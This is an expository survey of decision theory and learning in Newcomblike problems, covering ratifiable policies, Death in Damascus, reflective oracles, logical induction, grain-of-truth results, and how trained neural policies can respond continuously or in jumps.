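In a training game, each side tries to win and plays best responses. People who deal with a deployed AI system may respond in other ways. If an autonomous car drives cautiously on randomly chosen days, and other drivers cannot tell which days, its caution makes journeys somewhat longer and prevents accidents. But if all such cars are always cautious and other drivers know it, those drivers will cut in front of the cars, so journeys will take even longer and caution will prevent fewer accidents.

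In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study Newcomblike decision processes, in which rewards and moves between states can depend on the agent's policy as well as on its state and action. Performative reinforcement learning allows the same dependence but retrains the agent in separate rounds, while the agents Bell and colleagues study learn from each reward as it arrives.

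The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one that holds a small prize. A predictor has already put a large prize in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box. In Bell and colleagues' version, the prizes are worth 10 and 5, and an agent that takes only the opaque box with probability p finds it full with probability p. Taking only the opaque box therefore yields 10p on average, and taking both yields 10p + 5. Taking both is better by 5 for any p, yet the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always takes only the opaque box.

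In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict his policy, waits in one of the two cities. If the man stays with probability p, Death waits in Damascus with probability p. Survival has a utility of 10, so the expected utility is 10(1 − p) for staying and 10p for fleeing. The policy's expected utility is 20p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½.

A policy is ratifiable if every action it might choose is a best action, given how the environment responds to that policy. It corresponds to a stable model in the retraining loop, and like a stable model it need not be optimal. Two more of Bell and colleagues' examples show how much ratifiable and optimal policies can differ. In the coordination game, the agent plays against an opponent who draws from the same policy, and earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors,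 the opponent again draws from the agent's policy, and the agent earns 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss.

| Problem | Ratifiable policies, with average reward | Best policy, with average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always take both boxes (5) | Always take one box (10) |
| Death in Damascus | Mix evenly (5) | Mix evenly (5) |
| Coordination game | Always a (2); always b (1); a one third of the time (⅔) | Always a (2) |
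| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Mix evenly (−3) | Always make the same move (0) |

In the last row, the only ratifiable policy is the worst one. Repeating one move always produces a draw, but "always rock" is not ratifiable because paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock.

### What a learner can converge to

Bell and colleagues consider value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action from past rewards and favour the actions with the highest estimates. Their first theorem is that if such a learner's policy converges, the limit is ratifiable. They assume that the learner eventually almost always picks an action whose estimate is at or near the top, and that the estimates become accurate if the policy converges. Suppose the policy converged to a limit that chose action a, although action b had a higher expected reward under that limit. The estimate for b would eventually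 exceed the one for a, and the learner would stop choosing a, contradicting the assumption that the limit chooses a.

A learner that keeps exploring therefore cannot converge to taking one box in Newcomb's problem. If it converges, it earns 5 when it could have earned 10. A learner that stops exploring can get stuck taking one box, because it no longer finds out the reward for taking both. For such learners, the theorem requires only that the actions they still take have equal rewards, and any policy that always takes the same action meets that condition.

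Bell and colleagues next prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. This follows from Kakutani's theorem, since the policies that use only best actions form a convex set. Continuity also guarantees an optimal policy, because a continuous average reward has a maximum on the closed and bounded set of policies. They note that a discontinuous problem may have neither kind of policy.

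Death in Damascus no longer has a ratifiable policy if Death responds to the agent's policy with a threshold. This happens, for example, when Death knows the probability p that the agent goes to Damascus and waits there exactly when p is at least ½.

| Probability of staying | Death waits in | Best action | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < ½ | Aleppo | Stay | Flees more than half the time |
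| p = ½ | Damascus | Flee | Stays half the time |
| p > ½ | Damascus | Flee | Stays more than half the time |

In every row, the policy gives positive probability to an action that leads to certain death while the other action leads to certain survival, so no policy is ratifiable. The even mix is still optimal, with an average reward of 5, but it is no longer a best reply to itself. If Death's threshold is 0.7 instead, there is no optimal policy either, because the average reward rises towards 7 as p approaches 0.7 from below, then drops to 3 at 0.7.

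If Death instead draws one action at random from the man's policy and waits in the city where that action would take the man, Death is in Damascus with probability p, as in the original problem. The even mix is then ratifiable again.

### Do real predictors have to sample?

Bell and colleagues believe that many realistic cases are continuous. They argue that even someone with the agent's source code may be unable to extract exact action probabilities from it, but can always estimate them by running the agent repeatedly. A response based on these estimates depends continuously on the policy.

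The mathematics is sound if the number of draws has a limit, because the probability of each response is then a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, whatever rule the predictor applies to its draws. For example, if a man stays in Damascus with probability p and Death follows the majority of three draws, Death waits there with probability 3p² − 2p³. But a polynomial can be very steep. If Death follows the majority of 10,001 draws, a man who stays with probability 0.51 will find him in Damascus about 98% of the time. And if Death keeps drawing until he is 99% sure whether p is above or below ½, his response does jump at ½, although he may need more draws the closer p is to ½.

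Whether predictors have to sample depends on the agent. Many agents calculate their action probabilities explicitly before choosing at random, and a predictor that can read those probabilities can apply a threshold to them. Bell and colleagues remark elsewhere that the distribution is predictable to someone who knows the source code. The sampling argument is stronger for an agent that reaches its decision through a long series of random steps, such as a language model that reasons at length before answering. The probability of a final answer is then a sum over a huge number of possible chains of reasoning, and sampling may be the only practical way to estimate it.

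A predictor that also knows the seed of the agent's random number generator can compute the action itself. Death would then always be in the city the agent chooses, even if the agent randomizes. Bell and colleagues set this case aside because the reward then depends only on the action, which makes the problem an ordinary decision process. Both cities give a reward of 0, so a learner has no reason to prefer either.

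In *No Regrets* (2008), the philosopher Frank Arntzenius argues for continuity from physics. He admits that there could be no equilibrium if a predictor's behaviour jumps with the agent's state of mind, but replies that the laws of our world are plausibly continuous and that no system obeying them could be such a predictor. This rules out a perfect jump in a continuous quantity, but not a computer that compares a stored probability with ½, which in practice behaves like the threshold Death. Since the computer stores probabilities to finite precision, the agent has only finitely many policies, and these do not form a convex set.

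Sampling may also change what the agent ought to do. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a predictor that simulates the agent. An agent facing the boxes should then perhaps assign some probability to being in the simulation. Suppose this probability is ½ and the agent wants the real agent to be paid. With Bell and colleagues' prizes, taking one box adds 10 to the real agent's reward if this is the simulation, an expected gain of 5. Taking both boxes adds 5 if this is not the simulation, an expected gain of 2.5. An agent that considers only what its action causes would therefore take one box.

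### Learners that never settle

A learner may fail to converge even when a ratifiable policy exists. An ε-greedy learner chooses the action with the highest estimated reward, except that with a small probability ε it tries another. In Death in Damascus, it always chooses one of the two cities with probability 1 − ε, so it cannot converge to the even mix, which is the only ratifiable policy. With ε = 0.01, it earns about 0.2 on average, while the even mix would earn 5.

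A softmax learner can mix evenly. It chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^(Q/β), where Q is an action's estimated value and β is a temperature. As the temperature falls over time, the learner increasingly favors the actions with the highest estimated values. Bell and colleagues simulated such learners on a version of Death in Damascus where fleeing gives a reward of 5 even if Death is in Aleppo. The only ratifiable policy, which is also optimal, is to flee two thirds of the time. They set the temperature at step n to n^(−α) and ran at least 20,000 simulations for each value of α they tried. The learner reliably found this mix within 5,000 steps if the temperature fell slowly enough.

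Slow cooling does not help in their Repellor Problem, which has three actions arranged in a cycle. The expected reward of action i is

π(i+1) + 4 · 13³ · π(i) · (π(1) − ¼)(π(2) − ¼)(π(3) − ¼),

where π(i) is the probability of action i, action 4 means action 1, and the second term applies only when all three probabilities are at least ¼. The reward is continuous, because the second term shrinks to zero at the edge of that region. The only ratifiable policy is to mix evenly. Near the even mix, however, the second term is about 5π(i), so an action that is slightly more likely than the others also pays more. The learner then chooses it more often, which moves the policy away from the even mix. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner that keeps exploring while its temperature falls to zero almost surely never converges here.

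They conjecture that softmax learners also fail to converge in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, and their simulations support this. In their runs of an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01, the learner switched moves at longer and longer intervals, so even the overall share of each move did not appear to settle. Failing to converge is an advantage in this game, because at any given time this learner nearly always repeats one move, which gets an average reward of about −0.09, whereas the ratifiable policy gets −3.

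An agent can avoid these problems by assigning values to whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that scores each policy on a finite list by its worst-case expected reward and picks the best. In Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1, the agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below that, which is optimal. It also found the optimal policies in Death in Damascus and the coordination game. The agent needs no fixed point, because some policy on a finite list always has the highest score. If it knew that Death's threshold was 0.7 and could choose probabilities only in whole percentages, it would stay with probability 0.69 and earn 6.9. But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full reward table and the predictor's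 accuracy, so these tests involved no learning.

### Deliberation that ends in an equilibrium

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in 1983 to deal with cases like Newcomb's problem, where an action is evidence of something it does not cause. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) describes causal decision theory as recommending actions that cause good outcomes, even if they are signs of bad outcomes that they do not cause. In Death in Damascus, this advice is unstable. Once the man decides to stay, he has evidence that Death is in Damascus, so fleeing looks better, but once he decides to flee, staying looks better.

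Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process that may come to rest, and Arntzenius built a theory of rational choice on it. In Arntzenius's example, which he takes from Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to Johnny if he isn't one and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks he is a psychopath with probability 0.9 if he presses and 0 if he doesn't. If x is his probability of pressing, his probability of being a psychopath is 0.9x, and pressing is worth

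10 − 110 × 0.9x = 10 − 99x.

At first Johnny thinks he is unlikely to press, so pressing looks attractive. If he became certain that he would press, the value of pressing would fall to −89 and he would regret the decision. If he instead raises x, his probability of pressing, a little at a time, he stops at x = 10/99, where pressing and not pressing are equally good. (Arntzenius gives 10/110, but pressing is still worth 1 at that probability.) Arntzenius holds that a rational person's beliefs about their own actions must be in such an equilibrium. He assumes that the rule for revising those beliefs is continuous and applies Brouwer's theorem to it to prove that an equilibrium exists.

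The probability x describes what Johnny believes he will do, and he doesn't toss a coin. Joyce also lets deliberation end in a balance of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Arntzenius thinks that if Johnny later regrets his act, the regret counts against the act's rationality, and Joyce disagrees. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's proposal relies on a mistaken calculation of expected utility in many such cases, and tentatively defends Joyce's version.

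In *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, Halpern (2018) proves that a ratifiable act exists if randomising does not itself reduce the agent's utility and carries no evidence beyond that of the acts it mixes. To show why the second condition matters, he describes a predictor who puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, it expects the agent not to choose, but in the red box if it expects the agent to randomise. An agent who chooses either box should have chosen the other, and one who randomises should have chosen red. The predictor's response jumps because choosing red with probability 0.999999 counts as randomising and choosing it with certainty does not, even though a limited number of draws could not reliably tell those two policies apart.

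Halpern adds that the same proof shows Skyrms's deliberation converges. But Kakutani's theorem establishes only that deliberation has a possible resting point. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, warns that deliberation may fail to converge even when a ratifiable act exists. He also points out that a hostile predictor might foresee whether the agent will randomise, or even the outcome, and concludes that the existence of a ratifiable act is "not something that we are entitled to take for granted".

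### Whether a rational choice must be ratifiable

Philosophers disagree about what to do when no option is ratifiable. William Harper regards such cases as pathological and accepts that causal decision theory recommends nothing in them. Halpern replies that randomising takes mental effort, which is enough to produce such a case. Skyrms thinks that an agent who sees that nothing is ratifiable may as well choose the act with the highest current expected utility and accept the regret.

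Wolfgang Schwarz wants decision theory to give instructions for building an ideal agent, and such instructions should cover every case. In his variant of Death in Damascus, Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister kills anyone who ends up undecided. Picking a city gives a 40% chance of survival, and deliberating to an equilibrium gives none. Yet neither city is ratifiable, because once the agent has chosen one, the other offers better odds.

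One response is to measure how far each option is from being ratifiable. J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett propose comparing an option's value, given that the agent chooses it, with the value the alternative would have had. In Skyrms's Mean Demon case, a demon predicts which of two acts an agent will choose, and she loses 50 if it correctly predicts the first and 100 if it correctly predicts the second. Neither act is ratifiable, but she would regret the first by 50 and the second by 100, so the proposal recommends the first. The proposal doesn't need a fixed point when there are two options. However, Jack Spencer argues that it sometimes forbids an option that the agent will in fact take and that has the best prospects.

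Other critics object to equilibrium even where it exists. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood hold that deliberation should settle on an option, and Johnny's deliberation does not. Another objection is that in Newcomb's problem the ratifiable policy earns half of what the best one does. Causal decision theorists answer that the boxes are already full or empty when the agent chooses, and that the problem simply rewards irrational people. Many of them accept that it would be rational to become someone who takes one box, if one could do so before the prediction. A developer is in that position when training an agent that others have not yet learned to predict, and so has reason to care about the reward of the whole policy even if ratifiability is the right standard for each act.

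## Reflective oracles and other self-referring predictors

In Death in Damascus, Death predicts the man's policy, but the man cannot look up the prediction before he chooses. If he could, he would go to the other city and make the prediction false.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes the same difficulty in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. They cannot both predict each other, because the first would always copy the second and the second would always do the opposite of the first. If each ran the other's code to predict its choice, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish. A halting oracle, an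 imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program eventually stops, would not help, because it cannot in general predict programs that use a halting oracle themselves.

Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players randomise, but they treat players as separate from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted players to be ordinary parts of a program that simulates their whole environment, so they gave every program access to a reflective oracle. This is an idealised device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves.

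### The definition and the contrary program

The programs can toss coins and consult the oracle O. A query consists of a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1, and it asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle replies 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". It is reflective if, for every p and every M that is certain to stop with output 0 or 1,

O replies 1 with certainty when P(M outputs 1) > p, and

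O replies 0 with certainty when P(M outputs 1) < p.

When the two numbers are equal, O may return 1 with any probability. That probability is fixed for each query, but every call uses fresh randomness, so a program that makes the same query twice may get different results.

The contrary program M queries the oracle O on whether M itself outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs the opposite of O's answer. (Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program refer to its own source code.) If O answers 1 with probability a, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

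- If 1 − a were above ½, O would have to reply 1 with certainty. Then a = 1 and M never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − a were below ½, O would have to reply 0 with certainty. Then a = 0 and M always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
- So 1 − a = ½, and the oracle replies at random with a = ½, as the definition allows.

The oracle's random reply can be biased. If M queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.7 instead, then by the same argument M outputs 1 with probability 0.7, and the oracle replies "yes" with probability 0.3.

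Filling in the jump works for a reflective oracle because the added values are the probabilities of a random reply, and the program receives that reply. The contrary program therefore outputs 1 exactly half the time. The hospital forecast had the same structure, but filling in its jump did not help because a real city responds to a forecast of 0.5 in one definite way.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

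Handling one program is easy, but the oracle has to answer every query about every program consistently. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists by treating all its answers together as one point in an infinite-dimensional space.

1. A point consists of two lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The number query(M, p) is a proposed probability that the oracle replies 1 to the query (M, p), and eval(M) is a proposed probability that M outputs 1. A program's description here includes the current contents of its memory, so a half-finished calculation counts as a program too. The set of all points is convex. It is also compact if two points count as close when they nearly agree on finitely many chosen entries.

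2. A set-valued map f takes each point to the points that are consistent with it. In a consistent point, query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) > p and 0 if eval(M) < p, and it can be any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal. The value of eval′(M) depends only on the first thing M does:

| First step of M | eval′(M) |
|---|---|
| Stops with output 1 | 1 |
| Stops with output 0 | 0 |
| Stops with any other output | Anything from 0 to 1 |
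| Makes an ordinary calculation and continues as N | eval(N) |
| Tosses a coin and continues as N with probability r, otherwise as N′ | r · eval(N) + (1 − r) · eval(N′) |
| Sends the query (L, p) and continues as N after the reply 1, or as N′ after 0 | q · eval(N) + (1 − q) · eval(N′), where q = query(L, p) |

3. The permitted outputs form a non-empty, closed and convex set, because each entry is either a single number or the whole interval from 0 to 1.

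4. The map is upper hemicontinuous. The rules for eval′ only add and multiply a few entries, so they still hold in the limit. For query′, suppose a sequence of points has values of eval(M) that approach a limit above p. From some stage on, those values are themselves above p, so query′(M, p) is 1 from then on and also in the limit. The same reasoning works below p, and at p itself every value is allowed.

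5. In 1952 Ky Fan extended Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces of this kind. His theorem gives f a fixed point.

At this fixed point, let the oracle answer 1 to each query (M, p) with probability query(M, p). By induction on the number of steps T, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. If M halts with probability 1, these bounds converge to the same value as T grows, so eval(M) is the true probability that M outputs 1, and the oracle's answers satisfy the definition.

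If M might run forever, the bounds differ, and eval(M) can be anywhere between them. The oracle then treats M as a machine that always stops and outputs 1 with probability eval(M).

Fallenstein and colleagues also give a proof from Nash's theorem for a finite set of queries. Each program may consult the oracle at most B times, and only about queries in the set. For n queries, they build a game with n(2B + 1) players. One player per query chooses the reply. Choosing "no" earns p, and choosing "yes" earns, on average, the probability that the program outputs 1. Other players supply independent copies of each reply, and a variant of matching pennies forces the copies to have the same probabilities as the reply itself. The game for the contrary program has three players. Any method of finding Nash equilibria therefore also finds the oracle's replies.

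### Jumpy programs and exact probabilities

Programs need not behave smoothly, and can do completely different things after "yes" and after "no". But a program receives only the oracle's reply, not the probability of that reply, so a small change in the probability only slightly changes how often the program takes each branch. As with a predictor that can only sample a policy, the chance of each output within a given number of steps is a polynomial in the probabilities, and therefore continuous.

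Asking repeatedly does not avoid this. If the contrary program asks its question 10,001 times and does the opposite of the majority answer, its response is very steep, but a = ½ is still the solution. The program could also keep asking until it is 99% sure whether a is above or below ½, the method that made Death's response jump. But when a is exactly ½, the program has at least a 99% chance of asking forever. The oracle can choose within a wide range when a program may never stop, so a = ½ is still consistent.

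*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where continuity fails. A program sends one new query after another until it gets a "yes", then outputs 1 and stops. Suppose each of the first n queries gets "yes" with probability 1/n and all later ones get "no". The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches about 0.63 as n grows. But the probability of "yes" on each query approaches zero, and if every reply is "no", the program never stops and never outputs 1. The existence proof still holds because eval can take any value, including 0.63, for a program that never stops. No such jump can occur for a program that is certain to stop, because it stops with 99.9% probability within some fixed number of steps, and small changes in the replies hardly affect what it does in that time.

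No reflective oracle could exist if programs could read the oracle's probabilities. Suppose a program M looks up a, the probability that O replies 1 to the query (M, ½), and outputs 0 if a is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. M's output is then certain. If it is 1, then O must have a = 1, which makes M output 0. If it is 0, then O must have a = 0, which makes M output 1. The existence proof would fail because eval(M) would jump as query(M, ½) reaches ½, so the limit of a sequence of outputs might not be an allowed output at the limit of the inputs. Allowing values of eval(M) between 0 and 1 at the jump wouldn't help, because M never outputs anything at random.

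Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) show in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that estimating *a* to within ⅓ is enough for the contradiction. A program that computes this estimate without randomness always gives the same output, so *a* must be 0 or 1, and the estimate is precise enough to tell which.

To find out how powerful reflective oracles are, Leike and colleagues first prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. This means that an ordinary program can produce guesses for each reply probability that approach the right value, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. The program lists all queries and works in stages. At stage k it assigns the first k queries probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, runs the program in each query for k steps, and checks whether the outputs so far contradict the assignment. If they do, it tries another assignment,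 going back to earlier stages where necessary. The existence theorem implies that the search never runs out of candidates. Each stage has finitely many options, so the search eventually stops revising it.

No single program can solve the halting problem using whichever reflective oracle it is given, even though a reflective oracle answers questions about what every program will output. If one could, a program using this limit-computable oracle could work out what the oracle's successive guesses settle on. It could then calculate the oracle's reply about the program to within ⅓ and do the opposite, making the reply wrong.

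### Markets and truth

Two other constructions resolve the same paradox in related ways. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It runs an imaginary market in which a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and the prices are the probabilities. Traders are programs that decide how many shares to buy or sell as a function of the day's prices. Each day, the algorithm looks for prices at which the traders' combined orders can make at most a negligible profit, whichever statements turn out to be true.

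These prices exist by Brouwer's theorem. For a single statement, let T(v) be the number of shares that traders want to buy at price v, with sales counting as negative. If T is continuous, the map that takes v to v + T(v), cut off at 0 and 1, has a fixed point. At that point, either T(v) = 0, or the traders are buying at a price of 1, or they are selling at a price of 0, and in each case they cannot profit. The same argument works for a list of statements, and the algorithm searches for fractions close enough to a fixed point.

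Suppose a trader buys one share when the price is at most ½ and sells one when it is higher. At every price, that trader earns at least ½ in one of the two outcomes, so no price can prevent a gain. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow only continuous trading strategies. A trader may still switch steadily from buying one share at 0.49 to selling one at 0.51, but it then trades nothing at 0.50.

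The market's counterpart to the contrary program is the statement that its own price on day n is below ½. As n grows, the prices of these statements approach ½. Each statement is still either true or false, depending on whether its exact price is below ½, so a trader whose trades could jump as the price crossed ½ would profit. Traders in this market see exact prices, but their trades must vary continuously with those prices. Programs with a reflective oracle can respond discontinuously, but they never have access to exact probabilities.

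Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, apply the idea to formal languages. Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive language cannot consistently define which of its own sentences are true, because it could then state "this sentence is false". Christiano and colleagues instead add a symbol ℙ for the probability that the system itself gives to a sentence. If P is the actual assignment of probabilities, they require for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b that

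if a < P(φ) < b, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < ℙ(φ) < b".

The proof that such an assignment exists again uses the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. The map takes each P to the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every such inequality that holds for P. The inequalities have to be strict for the map to meet the theorem's continuity condition, because if a limit satisfies a strict inequality, so do all the assignments close enough to it, which is not true of an equation.

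Let G be the sentence "ℙ(G) < ½". If P(G) were below ½, P would have to assign G probability 1, and if it were above ½, P would have to assign G probability 0. Both are contradictions, so P(G) = ½. P then assigns probability 1 to ℙ(G) lying in any open interval around ½, such as 0.49 to 0.51, but only probability ½ to ℙ(G) being below ½. If the requirement covered exact values, P would assign probability 1 to ℙ(G) = ½, which implies that G is false, so P(G) would be 0 rather than ½.

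### Agents that predict each other

Fallenstein and colleagues use reflective oracles to define agents that can reason about one another. Suppose an agent must choose action 0 or action 1, with expected utilities u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1. It cannot always calculate these by simulation, because the environment may contain other agents that are simulating it. Instead, it writes a program E that simulates the consequences of both actions and outputs 1 with probability

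(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2,

which is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above ½, and does whatever the reply says. If action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75, then E outputs 1 with probability 0.375 and the agent takes action 0. To choose among more actions, the agent compares them one at a time with the best so far.

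The same setup works when several such agents share an environment. Each agent's program E calls the other agents' programs, but they all halt because each agent makes only one oracle call. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle meets the definition on their queries. All the agents' randomness comes from the oracle. In matching pennies, for example, each agent's two actions must have equal expected payoffs, so the oracle replies at random and each agent shows heads half the time.

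In these one-off games, the agents already have each other's source code, whereas Leike and colleagues consider agents who have to learn how others behave. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium if each gives positive prior probability to the strategies that the others actually use. Such a prior contains a "grain of truth". But a Bayesian player is usually more complicated than any strategy it considers, so two such players may each give the other's strategy no prior probability.

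A small set of strategies can avoid this. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such set contains the strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also in the set. But if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, a best reply may lie outside it.

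The strategies that programs can carry out with access to a reflective oracle form a very large set with the required property. The set contains every computable strategy and, for a broad range of priors over the set, the best replies of Bayesian players who hold those priors. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why a deterministic oracle could not close the same gap. The best predictor of everything that programs can do with such an oracle is never computable with that oracle. A stronger oracle can compute that predictor, but it also enlarges the class of things to predict, so the gap returns.

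In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one for repeated games with known payoffs. They also allow programs with more than two outputs. The oracle must then assign each program a list of probabilities that add up to one, and the fixed-point proof still works because the set of such lists is compact and convex. When players have different sets of actions, the oracle keeps a separate list for each type of output.

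If players don't know what game they are in, Bayesian reasoning may not lead to equilibrium. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players repeatedly play matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds, while the second always plays heads and wins one third. The second player could do much better by predicting the first. But each player's prior makes it very likely that any deviation leads to zero reward forever, so neither experiments. To avoid this, both papers use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts on it for a while and then draws again. The probability that each player is within ε of a best response then approaches 1 in any computable game, and the strategies can be limit computable.

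These results seem to conflict with a 2001 theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, which shows that if random real numbers slightly shift the payoffs of a game like matching pennies, rational players almost surely fail to learn to predict each other. Rational players randomise only when two actions are exactly tied, and a random shift almost surely breaks any tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework allows only countably many games, which excludes arbitrary real shifts. They add that the oracle determines how to count programs that never stop, which gives it enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the ties exact. The reply is sound for idealised players, but their randomising then depends on a device that balances their beliefs perfectly, which a trained model lacks.

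### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. When it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it may cooperate because it expects the copy to do the same, whereas both players defect in a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibrium for these agents and use reflective oracles to show that the agents can include one another in their priors.

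They also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor ρ that averages the predictions of all programs of a certain kind, giving more weight to simpler ones. The programs can query an oracle to find out whether the probability ρ gives to the next bit exceeds p. Unlike the mixtures built with reflective oracles, ρ gives no weight to the missing output of programs that never stop.

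Without that freedom, the proof that ρ exists requires the programs' true output probabilities to be continuous, and the program that waits for its first "yes" would violate that continuity. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require every program to fix a limit on its oracle calls before making the first one, separately for each bit it outputs. The limit can be random, and its average can be infinite. The drawback is that agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead and must all share one prior, while a reflective oracle allows unlimited planning and different priors.

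Kusum shows that a predictor has a practical advantage if hypotheses can use its forecasts. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the one before, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. Ordinary Solomonoff induction, which averages over computable hypotheses in a similar way, can fail to learn this rule. With a reflective oracle, one can define a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The predictor covers this hypothesis, so the predictor's total logarithmic loss can exceed that of the hypothesis by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the length of the rule's description. The predictor must therefore learn the rule.

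### Which oracle the agents share

The existence theorem does not guarantee a unique oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The oracle can consistently answer "yes" every time, answer "no" every time, or toss a fair coin. As with the forecast of a bank run, the response is self-fulfilling and has several fixed points.

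When two agents play the coordination game from the previous section, which rewards them only if their choices match, its three ratifiable policies become three Nash equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium has an oracle that produces it, so the same two programs can behave in three different ways, depending on the oracle. If one agent consulted an oracle that selects a and the other consulted one that selects b, neither would be rewarded, although each would be acting rationally by its own oracle.

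Programs that never stop constrain the oracle even less. Wyeth and colleagues note that the oracle can complete the output of such a program in any way. As a result, every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, although no single oracle works for all of them. Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether their inductor is unique once its prior is fixed.

All the results about players who learn to predict each other assume that the players use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They say it seems reasonable for a single agent that predicts both itself and its surroundings, and speculate that it might also suit members of a common culture or the parts of one mind. A player can learn to predict any opponent that needs no oracle, because the set of strategies defined by any oracle includes all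 the computable ones. Real AI systems are such opponents, but because they run without an oracle, they can only approximate the Bayesian reasoning that the theorems assume.

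## How learned policies come to respond in jumps

A program that consults a reflective oracle can respond in arbitrarily abrupt jumps, because the oracle randomises its answers at the rate needed for a fixed point to exist. Trained models have no such oracle, and most of the arguments in earlier sections require something about these models to be continuous. Whether that requirement is met depends on which of three maps the argument uses.

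| Map | Is it continuous? | Where jumps can enter |
|---|---|---|
| From input to output, with the weights fixed | Yes, for numerical inputs such as pixels | Always choosing the top-scoring option |
| From weights to behaviour | Yes, for the probability of each response | Always choosing the top-scoring option |
| From reward or data to the trained policy | Often not | Ties between actions; training runs that end in different places |

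A standard neural network is built from continuous operations, so its output scores vary continuously with its weights and with any numerical input. A language model turns its scores for the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) into probabilities, draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats. If responses have a maximum length, the probability of each response is a product of finitely many continuous functions of the weights, so it is also continuous. But it can still change sharply with the weights. If a small change in the weights raises the log-probability of each of 500 tokens by 0.01, the whole text becomes about 150 times as likely.

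Jumps appear when a system selects options by ranking their scores. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by 0.01. If it samples at the usual temperature of 1, it picks the higher-scoring token 50.25% of the time, and its behaviour hardly changes when the difference changes sign. If it always takes the top token, the same change reverses its choice. Mixture-of-experts models also make choices inside the network, sending each token to only a few of their sub-networks, so their output can jump when the ranking of the sub-networks changes. An agent that calls tools either sends an email or doesn't, but if it samples its tokens, the probability that it sends the email is still continuous in its weights.

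Text prompts of limited length form a finite set, and every function on a finite set of texts is continuous in the strict sense. Xu (2025) points out in *The Policy Cliff* that this applies to reward functions too. Even a reward function that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else is continuous. The jumps Xu studies arise when the reward function itself changes.

### From rewards to policies

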